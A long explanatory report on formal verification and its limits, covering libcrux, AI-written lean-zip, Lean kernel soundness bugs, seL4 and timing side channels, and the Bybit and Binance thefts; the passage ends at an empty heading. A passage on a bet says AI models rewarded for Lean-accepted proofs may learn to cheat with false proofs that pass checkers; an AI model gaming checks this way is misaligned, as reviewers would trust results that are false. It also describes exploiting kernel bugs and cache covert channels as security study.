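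He also warned that compilers can undo protection against timing attacks. ML-KEM, for example, has to turn a secret bit $b$ into 0 or 1,665. An if-statement could take a different amount of time for each value, so a careful programmer computes $-b$, which in binary is all zeros or all ones, and combines it with 1,665 using AND, so that the processor does the same work either way. But an optimising compiler can detect that only two results are possible and replace the arithmetic with a jump that depends on the secret bit. PQShield, a post-quantum cryptography company, describes a timing leak of this kind in ML-KEM code compiled with Clang 18. Cryspen tries to prevent such leaks through its coding style but proves nothing about timing in the compiled program. Bhargavan asks users who are seriously worried about side channels to talk to Cryspen before using libcrux.

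### The dispute over "verified"

Symbolic Software replied the same day, reporting the wrong constant and two more errors. One was a missing step in the specification of ML-KEM encryption. The other was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, fit in a single bit. A developer had added the lemma in an update whose title included "remove admit", where "admit" means to accept a statement without proof. The build settings skipped slow proofs by default, so the lemma was itself admitted.

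In all three places the Rust code was correct, so Bhargavan's claim holds if "verified code" means only the program that runs. Users had reason to expect more. Cryspen's description of the library, reproduced in Rust Digger's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024), lists the high-level ML-KEM code as formally verified, although the build accepted without proof the module that contains its encryption. Bhargavan also wrote that every change to the code must pass all the proofs again before developers accept it. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no script that turned the slow proofs on. It published file names and line numbers so others can check this. On the evidence available, its criticism of the documentation seems justified. Its word "vulnerabilities" fits less well for the four errors in specifications and proofs, which could not affect the running program.

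Both parties had an interest in the outcome. Cryspen sells high-assurance software, and Bhargavan had written the wrong constant himself. Symbolic Software sells security audits and released a competitor to hpke-rs in May 2026. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its GitHub account, closed its proposed fixes and adopted them four days later under the chief executive's name. Bhargavan's reply did not mention the repeating nonces in hpke-rs, but a Cryspen advisory from the same day, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), credits Kobeissi with reporting two of the bugs.

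Symbolic Software's later post, *The Verification Facade*, examined hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into F* for checking. A proof about the translation covers the Rust code only if the two behave the same way. The researchers wrote small test programs to find cases where they differ or where the translation leaves something out. One case involved the cipher ChaCha20, which rotates the bits of its numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The F* library specifies that rotation takes a number and returns a number, but not what it does to the bits. F* would therefore accept a broken cipher that rotates by 15, 11, 7 and 6. The researchers agreed that hax does verify simple code, such as loops that run a fixed number of times.

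Kobeissi compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library, AWS-LC, and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how they managed these failures, including how clearly they documented what was verified and whether they ran the proofs automatically. AWS (2024) states in its slides that every change to AWS-LC must pass all the formal verification before developers can submit it, which takes about half an hour. Keeping the proofs up to date took reasonable effort, with fixes in about 16 of 616 code changes in 2023. Kostic (2026), in *AWS-LC deploying formally verified PQ crypto at scale*, describes how Amazon has since adopted a version of ML-KEM with proofs for both its C code and its assembly.

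Running the proofs every time would have exposed the false lemma about 12-bit numbers. It would probably also have exposed the wrong constant, once somebody tried to finish the proof that depended on it. It would not have exposed the multiplication error, which someone could find only by reading the definition or testing it on a few numbers.

### lean-zip

The developers of libcrux left parts of their code unverified because proofs take a lot of work. AI agents have made that work much cheaper. Ten of them, working on their own, wrote and verified lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. They used Lean, a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems. One of their main theorems covers every string of bytes $x$ shorter than a gigabyte and every compression level $\ell$:

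$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x,\ell))=x$$

This rules out a compressor that damages files. But a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy the equation, so the agents proved further theorems about the compression format. The equation also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, while an attacker would send a file that no normal compressor would make.

The programming-languages researcher Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip with such files and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then asked the AI model Claude to find flaws. Claude wrote 48 malicious files by hand, based on past attacks on zlib, and set up 16 *fuzzers*, programs that feed software many altered inputs and detect crashes. The fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818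 times over about 19 hours.

They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. Claude, still unaware of the proofs, called it "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed". This is partly because Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without theorems. The result therefore supports writing such software in Lean, but does not show how much the proofs added.

The fuzzers did find two bugs outside the verified code. One was in lean-zip's archive reader, which had no theorems. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing the number with the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a listed content size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

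The more serious bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses for tasks such as reserving memory. To store $n$ bytes of data, the runtime reserves $24+n$ bytes, because it needs 24 for its own records. It does this sum with 64-bit numbers, which return to zero after $2^{64}-1$. If a ZIP file claims the largest possible size, $n=2^{64}-1$, the sum is

$$24+(2^{64}-1)=2^{64}+23,$$

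which a 64-bit number stores as 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes, too few even for its own records, and then allows the program to read up to $2^{64}-1$ bytes into that space. Whatever does not fit overwrites other data in memory. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 at the time.

If the agents had proved that the archive reader never requests more bytes than the file contains, the malicious file could not have exhausted the memory or triggered the overflow. But other Lean programs would still have been exposed to the faulty sum.

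Gopinathan compares these results with an earlier study of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like the source. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs and checks whether they behave the same when built with different compilers. They found errors in CompCert's front end, which was unverified at the time, but none in its verified optimisation steps after about six years of processor time. Other compilers had many bugs in the same steps.

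AI can also add proofs to existing cryptographic code without changing it, as *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) shows for two Rust libraries. People still supplied the statements of what each function should do, and the proofs do not cover timing. If AI keeps making proofs easier to produce, mistakes in those statements will probably cause a larger share of the remaining bugs.

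### Bugs in the Lean kernel

Every verified program also depends on the software that checked its proof. In Lean, that software is the *kernel*, a relatively small program that checks each step of a finished proof. Tools and AI agents can suggest any steps, because the kernel should reject the bad ones. A *soundness bug* makes a kernel accept a proof of something false. If the kernel accepts even one contradiction, such as $0=1$, a user can prove any theorem from it.

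On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with help from AI, that the Collatz conjecture is false. Lothar Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians have been unable to settle the conjecture for nearly a century. Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later Gopinathan traced the false proof to a bug in the kernel and reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

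The bug was in how the kernel handles definitions of new data types. A user might define a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. To check such a definition, the kernel builds a helper type that stands in for the list of trees. Some types have a parameter that none of their data uses, and the kernel dropped these parameters when it built the helper type, without checking what the user had supplied for them. An attacker could hide an invalid expression in one, such as an expression that reads a value of one type as if it belonged to an unrelated type. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) uses this bug to prove that $0=1$, with no extra axioms and the strictest checking turned on.

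skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, reproduces long extracts from the account by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. It explains that nanoda did check the unused parameter but had a different bug, which made it accept the particular invalid expression that Kumar's proof contained. Another user had reported the nanoda bug, and its fix was about a week old. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both bugs came to light at about the same time because AI models had become good enough to find them.

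De Moura concluded that a second checker is still a good defence, provided that users keep both up to date, because the false proof needed a different bug in each. This is reasonable, but the checkers don't fail independently, since an attacker who knows both can look for one false proof that both accept. Kumar's proof shows that this is possible. A second checker also helps less when it shares code or design with the first. Brossard's proof passed leanchecker, another of Lean's own tools. The checker lean4lean has the July bug too, because its developers copied that part of its design from Lean's kernel.

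The bug probably did not affect proofs written in the ordinary way. Lean's front end, which translates source code into the form that the kernel checks, does check the unused parameter and rejects the invalid expression. Kumar's proof bypassed the front end by using a *metaprogram*, code that runs inside Lean while it processes a file, to send the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura also stressed that the mistake was in the program, not in Lean's logic. A project that had imported a malicious library could still be affected, so Brossard recommended rechecking security-critical proofs with the repaired kernel.

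### More checkers

"AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels," de Moura said in a comment that Brossard quotes, and he expected more such cases. Patrick Hulin had already found another Lean kernel bug that month with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to release notes from Lean (2026). In September the developers fixed three more ways to prove a contradiction, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found using the company's internal models, according to the notes for version 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026).

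One of the September bugs also affected the up-to-date version of nanoda, which did not have the July bug. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it must not let a program extract data from a proof. Otherwise someone could take two proofs that a number exists, one using 0 and the other using 1, and conclude that $0=1$. The kernel therefore has to check whether a value is a proof before it allows the extraction. When it could not tell, it assumed the value was not a proof and allowed the extraction instead of rejecting the value. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, which had the July bug, does not have this one.

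Another of the September bugs resembled the one in lean-zip's runtime. Lean keeps a 32-bit count of how many places are using each piece of data, and an attacker could make the count overflow. Lean would then free memory that was still in use. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of available memory, this could lead to a proof of a contradiction. A checker that does not use Lean's runtime was safe.

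Lean's developers say that all three bugs require deliberately constructed input. They matter to people who check proofs from strangers or AI models, but not to a team that only processes its own code. For untrusted proofs, the developers recommend Comparator, a tool that confirms that a proof proves the intended statement and uses only permitted axioms, then passes it to the kernel. The July bug got past Comparator too, so the Lean (2026) notes for that fix advise people who may face malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. The developers also promised to invest in more independent checkers.

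A proof can also mislead when the kernel works correctly. Anthropic has published a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the security firm Trail of Bits later produced a very short one, described in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*. It used a function that cuts a piece out of a text. When given an impossibly distant position, the function returned nothing according to its logical definition, but the compiled version returned the whole text. The proof used both results to derive a contradiction. The kernel never checked the compiled result, because the proof relied on a feature that lets users trust the compiler's results as an extra axiom. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list for this proof included the extra one. The list for Kumar's false proof had shown nothing suspicious.

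Other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs. Lawrence Paulson, whose 1999 TLS proof came up earlier, noted in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on the blog Machine Logic, that people had found some in Isabelle, the system he helped to create. One remedy is to verify the checker. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar's company uses a verified checker called Candle, and Kumar released the false Collatz proof partly to publicise the company. The developers of lean4lean are working towards a similar proof for Lean, but the handling of nested types, where the July bug was, is among the last parts left to cover.

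The same post announces a $256 bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas. Max bets that by September 2027 someone will post an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator but is wrong, and that experienced Lean programmers will examine it for at least 48 hours without finding the error. AI companies increasingly train their models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, and Max thinks models trained this way consistently learn to cheat. Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, also expects more soundness bugs but thinks people will notice when a proof exploits one. For example, anyone who rewrites the hidden definition in the Collatz proof as ordinary source code immediately gets an error. Thomas worries more about very long proofs, because a small trick that is easy to find in a short file could be very hard to find in 100 million lines of AI-written code.

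## The seL4 kernel and the hardware beneath it

The cryptographic libraries and proof checkers in the last section run on an operating system. The *kernel*, at its centre, decides what memory each program may use, when it runs and which devices it can reach. The kernel can read every key on the machine, so an attacker who controls it doesn't need to break a cipher. Heiser writes in *seL4* (2026) that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code and probably thousands of bugs, and Linux alone has about ten critical exploits a year.

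seL4, which Gernot Heiser helped to create, has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines. It is a *microkernel*, so it does only the work that needs full control of the processor. File systems, network software and device drivers run as ordinary programs. A program can use a piece of memory or a communication channel only if it holds a *capability* for it, a permission that the kernel stores and programs cannot forge. In a payment terminal, for instance, the network driver would have no capability for the memory that holds the signing key. An attacker who took over the driver still could not read the key, provided that the kernel enforces capabilities correctly.

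### From the specification to the machine code

The central theorem about seL4, called *functional correctness*, compares its C code with an *abstract specification*, which describes in formal logic what the kernel may do in response to each request. Let $s$ be the starting state and $a$ any sequence of events, such as requests from programs and timer interrupts. The theorem is that for every $s$ and $a$,

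$$\text{results}_{\text{C code}}(s,a)\subseteq\text{results}_{\text{specification}}(s,a)$$

The code can therefore do only what the specification allows. For example, the specification never allows the kernel to write past the end of a buffer, so the code cannot do it.

The researchers finished this proof on 29 July 2009. It uses 200,000 lines to verify 8,500 lines of C. Heiser puts the effort at 11 person-years, excluding the reusable tools that the team built. Other members of the team give a figure of 25 person-years, which probably includes the tools. AI can now do some of this work, as it did for lean-zip. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

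A specification can itself be insecure, so the team proved further theorems about it. In 2011 Thomas Sewell and colleagues proved *integrity*, meaning a program can change only what its capabilities allow. In 2013 Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in a paper also titled *seL4*, proved *confidentiality*, meaning a program cannot learn another program's data without authorisation. They assumed an attacker who controls every program on the machine and knows all the code, but not the data the kernel is supposed to keep secret.

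Both theorems are about the specification, which is much easier to reason about than the C code. Integrity carries over to the code directly, but confidentiality can be lost. If the specification lets the kernel answer some request with either 0 or 1, the code could answer with one bit of another program's key and still satisfy the specification. Murray and colleagues therefore had to remove from the specification every free choice whose outcome a program could observe. This took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

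The proof also exposed leaks that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability for it disappears, so a program that gave up its own capability could find out whether another program still had one. The theorem now holds only if whoever sets up the system keeps a spare capability that no program can delete.

On some processors, a separate tool also proves that the compiled machine code behaves as the C proof assumes, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists all of these proofs for one 32-bit Arm board. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced the machine-code proof for RISC-V, a 64-bit processor design. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the verification work, finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm only in August 2026. For Intel processors,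 *Verified Configurations* lists functional correctness but no security theorems. All of the proofs are for the kernel running on a single processor core.

### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind these theorems. What an attacker would gain depends on which assumption fails.

| Assumption | What an attacker could gain if it fails |
|---|---|
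| About 340 lines of assembly code, which enter and leave the kernel, are correct | Access to another program's data, or control of the kernel |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel in a correct state | A system that breaks the rules from the start, for example with a program already able to write to the kernel's memory |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | A crash, or continued access to memory that the kernel has taken away |
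| Devices do not write to memory they shouldn't | Control of the kernel, by telling a network card to overwrite it |
| The hardware works as documented | Access to any memory, if a fault changes the tables that record who may use what |
| Information does not leak through timing | Secrets, but no power to change anything |

Many computers have an IOMMU, which limits the memory a device can reach. None of seL4's verified configurations covers the IOMMU, so developers have to verify the driver of any device that writes to memory directly, or do without the device. The assumption that the hardware works correctly can fail even on a chip that passed its tests. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighboring rows.

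These assumptions have failed in practice, though usually with limited damage. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. In that time, developers have found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel.

Two of the flaws that developers fixed in July 2026 also affected verified configurations, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026). On some 32-bit Arm systems, a program with enough capabilities could request a cache clean for a page of memory that was no longer in place. The kernel tried to use the missing page, and the whole machine crashed. The proof had assumed that cache operations do not affect the kernel's behaviour.

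The other flaw affected Arm systems that run guest operating systems in virtual machines. The kernel did not properly save a register called PAR_EL1 when it switched between guests, so one guest could overwrite a value that another was about to read. Murray and colleagues had described this kind of failure in 2013. They wrote that if the kernel mishandled extra registers on a new processor, the proof might still hold even though information could pass between programs.

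Flaws in unverified configurations can be worse. On Intel processors, a malicious guest and the program managing it could together run their own code inside the kernel. Other flaws are of little use to an attacker. In a 2024 discussion on the seL4 mailing list, the developer Indan Zupancic worked out that one bug would normally halt the machine. An attacker could use it to change the kernel's memory only on an unusual system, and then only by writing the number 1 in one of a few places. The next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of the code outside the proofs. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the developers thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the problems.

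### Sending a message through a cache

Unlike these bugs, timing leaks can occur even when the kernel and processor both work as designed. *Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2018) measured such leaks on seL4. The first-level data cache on the Intel test machine held 512 *lines* of 64 bytes each, arranged in 64 *sets* of eight. The address of a piece of data determines which set it goes into.

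Suppose one program, the Trojan, can read a password but has no capability to send it anywhere. Another, the spy, can use the network but cannot read the password. They take turns on the same core, and the spy times accesses to its own memory, as in the 2006 attack on AES.

1. The spy reads 32 kilobytes of its own memory, which fills all 64 sets.
2. The kernel switches to the Trojan. To send the number 37, the Trojan reads eight lines of its own memory that belong in set 37, pushing out the spy's data.
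3. The kernel switches back. The spy reads its memory again and times each set. Set 37 is slow, because its data has to come from further away.

With 64 possible numbers, each round can send $\log_2 64=6$ bits. Ge and colleagues tested this cache and measured a leak of about 4 bits per round. Each program reads only its own memory, so the confidentiality theorem is still true. The theorem's model of the processor includes memory and registers, but not how long a read takes.

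Programs that share a kernel can still leak data through the cache, even when each has its own part of it. In another test, the sender signalled by making one of three kernel requests or none. Each choice made the kernel use different parts of the cache, and the receiver could partly tell the choices apart by counting slow reads. This sent 395 bits per second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in about two-thirds of a second.

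An attacker can sometimes steal a secret key without a Trojan. Some decryption software processes the key one bit at a time, squaring a number for every bit and doing an extra multiplication only when the bit is 1. Ge and colleagues reproduced an attack on GnuPG, an encryption program, in which a spy program on a different core monitors the part of the cache that holds the squaring code. The extra multiplication lengthens the gap before the next squaring, so the spy program can tell from the gaps which bits are 1 and which are 0.

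### Spectre

The *Spectre* attacks, which became public in 2018, can make an ordinary program act as the Trojan. When a processor reaches a decision in a program, it often guesses the outcome and starts executing the instructions that would follow. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but any data it fetched stays in the cache.

Suppose a service has a list of 16 values. It checks that the position a user asks for is between 0 and 15, reads the value there, and looks that value up in a second table. An attacker makes many valid requests, so that the processor predicts the check will pass, and then asks for position 5,000, where the service keeps a secret. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the secret, say 83, and fetches entry 83 of the second table. When the check fails, the processor discards both results, and the service returns an error. But entry 83 is still in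 the cache, and the attacker can use timing to identify it and so learn the secret.

A proof that this service never reads outside its list would succeed, because the instructions after a failed check never run in the usual model of a processor. Adding the discarded reads to the model would expose the problem, but whoever writes the proof would then need to know what each processor does when it guesses, and manufacturers keep much of this secret.

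### Time protection

Ge and colleagues proposed that kernels prevent timing leaks as a basic function, just as they already prevent programs from reading each other's memory. With *time protection*, as they called it, the kernel stops programs from sharing hardware whose state affects speed, either by dividing the hardware between them or by resetting it at every switch from one program to another.

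It can divide the larger caches by choosing which memory to give each program. Memory comes in pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, and the address of a page determines which group of cache sets its data can occupy. These groups are called *colours*. If a cache holds $S$ bytes, each set holds $w$ lines and a page is $P$ bytes, then

$$\text{number of colours}=\frac{S}{w\times P}$$

The second-level cache in the Intel machine holds 256 kilobytes in sets of eight lines. With 4-kilobyte pages, this gives $256/(8\times4)=8$ colours. The kernel can give four colours to each of two programs, so neither can push the other's data out of the cache. The first-level cache holds 32 kilobytes, also in sets of eight, so it has $32/(8\times4)=1$ colour and the kernel cannot divide it. The kernel has to *flush*, or empty, this cache at every switch between programs, and do the same for the memory that the processor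 uses to guess what a program will do next.

Flushing creates a leak of its own, because the processor must copy any changed data back to main memory before emptying the cache, and the switch takes longer if the last program changed more data. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time after the last program's turn ended, long enough for the slowest possible flush. In the tests, this was about 60 microseconds. Each program also gets its own copy of most of the kernel, and its devices cannot interrupt another program's turn.

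These measures reduced the leak through the kernel from 0.79 bits per round to 0.0006, which the researchers consider closed or negligible. They also hid the GnuPG key from the spy. Most test programs on the Intel machine slowed down by less than 2% when they had only half the cache, and the fixed wait added less than 1%. However, the system must not run the Trojan and the spy at the same time on different cores, because they could communicate by varying how heavily they use the connection to main memory. Ge and colleagues thought current hardware probably could not prevent this.

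### Hardware that the kernel cannot reset

Time protection works only if the kernel can reset everything it cannot divide. Sison recalls in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the Intel processor and both Arm processors in the early studies had no instructions to flush many parts of a core, and some of those parts could not be switched off either. The Intel processor could not flush the first-level cache alone. It could only flush all its caches together, which takes too long to do at every switch.

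Ge and colleagues worked around this by having the kernel read enough data to push everything else out of the first-level cache. Whether this removes everything depends on the processor's rule for replacing cache lines, which Intel does not document. A leak of 0.05 bits per round remained in the second-level cache. It fell to about 0.006 when they turned off the *prefetcher*, which loads data that a program is likely to need, so the prefetcher probably still held state from the previous program. These processors are now old, but Sison writes in 2026 that modern hardware still largely lacks some features that time protection needs.

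Sison's group at UNSW Sydney developed a prototype RISC-V processor with ETH Zürich that provides them. Its new instruction, `fence.t`, flushes all the state inside a core and then waits until a time the kernel has set. The kernel can also divide the largest cache into parts of different sizes and flush each part separately. Colouring allows only equal parts, which wastes memory.

The researchers are now extending seL4's proofs to include time protection. They found no feasible way to verify clearing a cache by pushing out old data, because that requires an exact model of how each cache replaces its lines. With a flush instruction, the proof needs only a statement of what the instruction does. The finished theorem will therefore apply only to processors that have such an instruction, and will assume that the manufacturer built it correctly. This is still a considerable advance on 2013, when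 Murray and colleagues thought that timing leaks on ordinary hardware could at best be slowed.

### The gap between the kernel and its applications

Sison also found something missing at the other end of the proofs, where applications use the kernel. To prove that an application is correct, a developer needs to know what each request to the kernel does. seL4's manual explains this in English, and a proof needs the same information as a precise rule, giving what must be true before the request and what will be true afterwards. For the request `Recv`, which receives a signal from another program, a simplified rule might be:

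- Before the request, a signal is waiting.
- Afterwards, the program has the signal, and nothing else that it can see has changed.

Researchers verified the main message-handling loop of Microkit, a framework for building systems on seL4, by assuming that seL4 obeys rules of this kind, but nobody had proved that it does. The functional correctness proof shows that seL4's code matches its abstract specification, but the developers had not proved that the specification matches what a reader of the manual would expect.

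The hardest rules to prove are for requests that have to wait. If no signal is available, the kernel suspends the program that called `Recv`. Other programs may then make any number of unrelated requests before one of those programs sends the signal and the kernel wakes the first program. A proof has to combine these many kernel events into the single request that the first program made, and show that nothing in between changed anything that program relies on. As far as Sison's group could find, no earlier project had attempted this for requests that wait for another program.

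The proofs are almost complete for a few requests. Sison describes a missing proof, not a known bug. The situation resembles that of WPA2 before KRACK, when two proofs existed but nobody had proved that they fitted together. If the kernel and the manual disagreed on some detail, an attacker might be able to exploit an application that its developers had proved correct.

### The helicopter tests

The best-known practical test of seL4 came from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme that the US military research agency DARPA began in 2012. One of its test vehicles was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. At the start, professional attackers could take over the helicopter fairly easily. Engineers then rebuilt the software on its mission computer so that seL4 kept the parts separate, with some of the older software running in virtual machines.

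In 2015 the attackers tried again. They had six weeks and started with access to one part of the helicopter's computer system, which Quanta Magazine described in 2016 as more access than a real enemy could expect. They could not get from there to the flight controls. In February 2017 the helicopter came under attack during a flight, from malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The safety pilot on board did not touch the controls. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) that the attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight.

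The comparison is useful because the same helicopter had been easy to attack before the work. However, the engineers had both divided up the software and put it on a verified kernel, so the tests cannot show how much of the improvement came from the proofs. An unverified microkernel might also have survived six weeks of attacks. Heiser points out that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in three commercial microkernels with a similar design, which is one reason to think that the proofs matter. DARPA also invited hackers at the 2021 DEF CON conference to "steal this drone", and none of them compromised its seL4-based system.

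Isolation also has a limit that no kernel proof can remove. An attacker who controls the camera software can still switch off the camera or send false pictures to the ground, because the software needs the capabilities to control the camera and send pictures.

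## The Bybit and Binance thefts: sound signatures and deceived people

Like the camera software on DARPA's helicopter, people who hold signing keys have permissions that an attacker can misuse. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by getting its staff to sign, without stealing a key or forging a signature. In October 2026, Binance, the largest exchange, lost about $6.3 billion to attackers who had reached the service that signs its payments. Reuters' *FBI says North Korea was responsible for $1.5 billion ByBit hack* (2025) reports that the FBI blamed the Bybit theft on North Korean hackers it calls TraderTraitor. The FBI later blamed the same group for the Binance theft, in which North Korea denies any part.

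### A wallet with several keys

The owner of a secret key can use it to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A cryptocurrency payment is a signed message on a blockchain, and no bank can reverse it. Exchanges pay customers from *hot wallets*, which are connected to the internet, and keep larger sums in *cold wallets*, which are harder to reach.

Bybit's cold wallet was a *smart contract*, a program stored on the Ethereum blockchain, and Bybit's staff operated it through a website called Safe{Wallet}. It required at least three signatures. If $m$ is a complete transaction, with its recipient, its amount and any further instructions, then

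$$\text{the wallet executes } m\;\Longrightarrow\;\text{at least three authorised keys signed } m$$

A thief with two stolen keys therefore gets nothing, and neither do two dishonest employees. The security proof for a signature scheme uses a forgery game like the one for CBC-MAC, in which the adversary wins only by producing a valid signature on a message that the key holder never signed. The game allows the adversary to trick the key holder into signing something harmful but doesn't count that as a win, so the theorem was still true after the theft.

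Extra signatures protect against deception only if the attacker has to deceive each signer separately. Suppose each of three signers would approve a bad transaction one time in 100. If their mistakes are independent, all three would approve it one time in a million. But if all three rely on the same web page, anyone who can alter the page may deceive them all at once.

### How Bybit's staff signed the wrong transaction

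The attackers started with Bybit's supplier, Safe{Wallet}. On 4 February, one of its developers downloaded what seemed to be a stock-investment simulator onto a Mac, probably because someone had tricked them, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The developer was one of very few people with high-level access. The attackers stole *session tokens*, temporary credentials that a cloud service issues after a successful login, so they did not need to pass the multi-factor login.

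An archived copy of the website from 19 February already contains the attackers' code, according to Elastic's *Bit ByBit*. Two days later Bybit's signers used the site to approve what looked like a routine transfer. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked out from the code what happened next:

1. The code checked whether the transaction was for Bybit's wallet. For other customers the site worked normally.
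2. It saved a copy of the transaction that the signer wanted, and replaced it with another.
3. It sent the replacement to the signer's own wallet software or device, which asked for approval and signed it.
4. It then put the original transaction back, next to the new signature, and passed both on for the other signers to see.

| | Ordinary transfer to a hot wallet | What the signers signed |
|---|---|---|
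| Recipient | Bybit's hot wallet | A contract written by the attackers |
| Amount | The ether to be moved | 0 |
| Operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, a "delegatecall" |
| Data | Empty | An instruction named "transfer", with an address |

A delegatecall runs another contract's code as if it were part of the wallet, so that code can change the wallet's records. One of those records was the address of a second contract, which held the wallet's rules, including the requirement for three signatures. The attackers' "transfer" instruction had the same name as the one ordinary tokens use, but instead of moving money, it replaced that address with the address of a contract the attackers controlled.

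The attackers submitted the signed transaction to the blockchain themselves. The wallet checked the signatures against the replacement transaction, found them valid and executed it. The wallet then followed the attackers' rules, and they withdrew more than 400,000 ether. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the attackers removed their code from the website two minutes after the attack.

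The key holders had therefore signed this message without intending this transfer. What they saw has to be partly inferred. Rivas and colleagues assume that the website showed the intended transfer. The signers' own devices received the replacement, but some devices can't display the contents of such a message, so the owner has to approve it without seeing them. Others would have shown the fields in the table, with the data as a long string of digits and letters. The clearest warning was a 1 where there was usually a 0, but that was not conclusive, because Bybit had made a genuine delegatecall on 14 January to move a different token.

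One cryptographic check would have failed, because the signatures stored with the original transaction were valid only for its replacement. Safe's server apparently accepted the mismatched pair. It now rejects such pairs, which would have stopped this version of the attack. But Rivas and colleagues point out that attackers who controlled the website's code could also have changed what it displayed. They could then have stored the replacement with its matching signatures and shown the signers something else.

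The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that outside investigators had found no vulnerabilities in the contracts or the website's source code. That seems slightly generous, given the missing check. But even a machine-checked proof about the source code would not have prevented the theft, because the attackers changed the copy that the website sent to its users. Bybit's trusted computing base included a laptop at another company. Bybit also used AI to look for suspicious behaviour, but according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM, this system was probably not meant to monitor a supplier's laptop or changes to the supplier's website.

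### Five months of preparation at Binance

In June 2026 an engineer on Binance's wallet team clicked a search advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers knew the engineer's role and who else was on the team, according to *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026).

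In September, someone posing as a project director used a genuine recruitment site to contact a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. A supposed HR representative shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to build trust. The engineer also had a video call with the "chief executive" of the nonexistent company (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). Near the end of the second interview, the engineer was told to download a coding assignment onto a work computer. The assignment installed malware that Binance's security software did not detect.

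On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet engineers, including the one they had first targeted in June. That engineer's computer held a token for deploying *containers*, which are packaged programs, on Binance's servers. On 29 October the attackers used the token to install their own program, which sent payment requests to the service that signs for Binance's wallets.

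The service signed them. At 20:05 UTC the hot wallets began sending out money, and within four minutes they had sent 233 million units of the currency XRP to the attackers. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the first transfers were worth almost $400 million and that $1.4 billion in bitcoin followed. Binance suspended withdrawals, but the attackers had obtained other authorisations, so some transfers continued while Binance worked out how to revoke them. The last transfer was at 23:56, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). About $2.85 billion of the stolen money has since been frozen.

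Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. The attackers did not need a key because the signing service returned a signature for each message they sent, as the challenger does in the forgery game. Bybit's thieves had to deceive people at the moment of signing, but the published accounts of the Binance theft do not mention anyone approving the payments.

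### The hijacked AI tool

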